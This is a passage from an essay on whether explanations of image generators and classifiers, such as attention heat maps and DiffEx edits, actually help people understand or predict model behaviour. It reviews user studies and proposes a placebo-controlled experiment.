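*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* includes a pilot test with eight people with backgrounds in machine learning, visualization or image generation. They answered questions such as whether "apple" or "red" stabilized first and how many phases the process had. Most correctly answered four, but the tool always divides the timeline into four phases, so their answers show that they could read the screen but do not show that they had learned something about the model. The paper calls the pilot "formative" and warns that users may treat the maps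 as proof of cause and effect.

One participant reported that the interface could load the wrong map for a pair of words, and the developers fixed the bug. Deliberately showing people wrong maps would be a good way to test whether the correct maps help them.

### Heat maps against edited pictures

The most direct comparison of heat maps with another kind of explanation concerns a classifier, not an image generator. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, which uses an image generator to edit one attribute of a picture at a time and measures how the classifier's score changes. If adding a crest to a bird raises the score for one species, the classifier is probably sensitive to crests.

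In one study, 35 people saw an original picture of a bird, an edited one and an explanation, and chose which of four attributes best explained the edit. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations came from DiffEx, Grad-CAM heat maps or StylEx, an older method that, like DiffEx, edits pictures.

| Attribute | Grad-CAM | StylEx | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 36% | 68% | 88% |
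| Feather texture | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| Head colour | 59% | 91% | 97% |
| Colour of the upper parts | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Average of all eight attributes | 53% | 76.5% | 88.4% |

DiffEx had a large advantage because participants also saw the attribute's name, supplied by a vision-language model. StylEx gave no names, so its lead over Grad-CAM on seven of the eight attributes is better evidence for edited pictures. It probably scored higher because a heat map over a bird's head shows where to look but doesn't distinguish the crest from the head's colour.

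Even so, the test measured whether people could name an edit, not whether they could predict how the classifier would label another bird. Kazimi and colleagues also didn't test explanations of how a generator makes a picture.

### Predicting the next picture

There is good evidence that people like explanations of text-to-image models and feel they have learned from them. There is some evidence that tools containing explanations help people make better pictures, but not that the explanations cause the improvement. There is the least evidence that explanations help people predict what a model will do. The studies of Diffusion Explainer, PromptCharm, the relevance maps and the step-by-step tool report no test of this. The closest evidence is Evirgen's finding that people learned new keywords, since someone who knows what a keyword does should be better at predicting its effect.

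Researchers who study language models use "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people's predictions before and after they see an explanation, so that the explanation isn't credited with what they could already guess. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends this kind of test from classification to generated text. Neither paper studies images, but the method would also work for image models.

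### How a helpful map can be unfaithful

Suppose a PromptCharm user asks for a cat, gets a picture without one and sees that "cat" has a pale background. They raise the slider, the cat appears, and they credit the display. But they could already see that the cat was missing, and the slider changes the model's computation regardless of what the display shows, so a wrong display could have led to the same successful edit.

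To detect the difference, researchers could first measure what each word does. For a prompt containing "mouse", they would generate pictures from, say, 20 samples of starting noise, with and without the word, and count how often a mouse appears. They would then show people one of the original pictures and ask whether the mouse would usually remain if they deleted "mouse". After answering, each person would see one of three displays and answer again:

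- the real attention map for the word
- a placebo map in the same colours, made by a segmentation program that simply outlines the mouse
- the measured effect of deleting the word in a separate set of pictures

If people rated the attention map and the placebo equally helpful, and the map improved their predictions no more than the placebo did, the map's apparent value would come from outlining the object. The third display, which shows the measured effect, checks that the task is possible. If even that didn't help, we couldn't conclude anything about attention, because the question or the display would be too confusing.

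The choice of prompts matters a great deal because, in most of them, deleting an object's name probably removes the object, and people could predict that by common sense. The test needs to include many words like "mouse" in Zawar and colleagues' example, which had a strong heat map but little effect on the picture, as well as words that the picture depends on.

Researchers should also compare the attention scores directly with the measured effects, without involving people. If a map matches those effects well but is too hard to read, the display needs work. People could also predict well from an image gallery that contains nothing about the computation. Good predictions alone therefore aren't evidence that an explanation describes what happens inside the model, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

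Deleting a word also tests something different from blocking attention to it. If "office desk" is enough to produce a mouse, the model may still draw one after the word "mouse" is deleted, even though it used that word in the original run. Researchers would therefore need a second set of measurements, keeping the prompt unchanged and blocking attention to the word at every layer and step.
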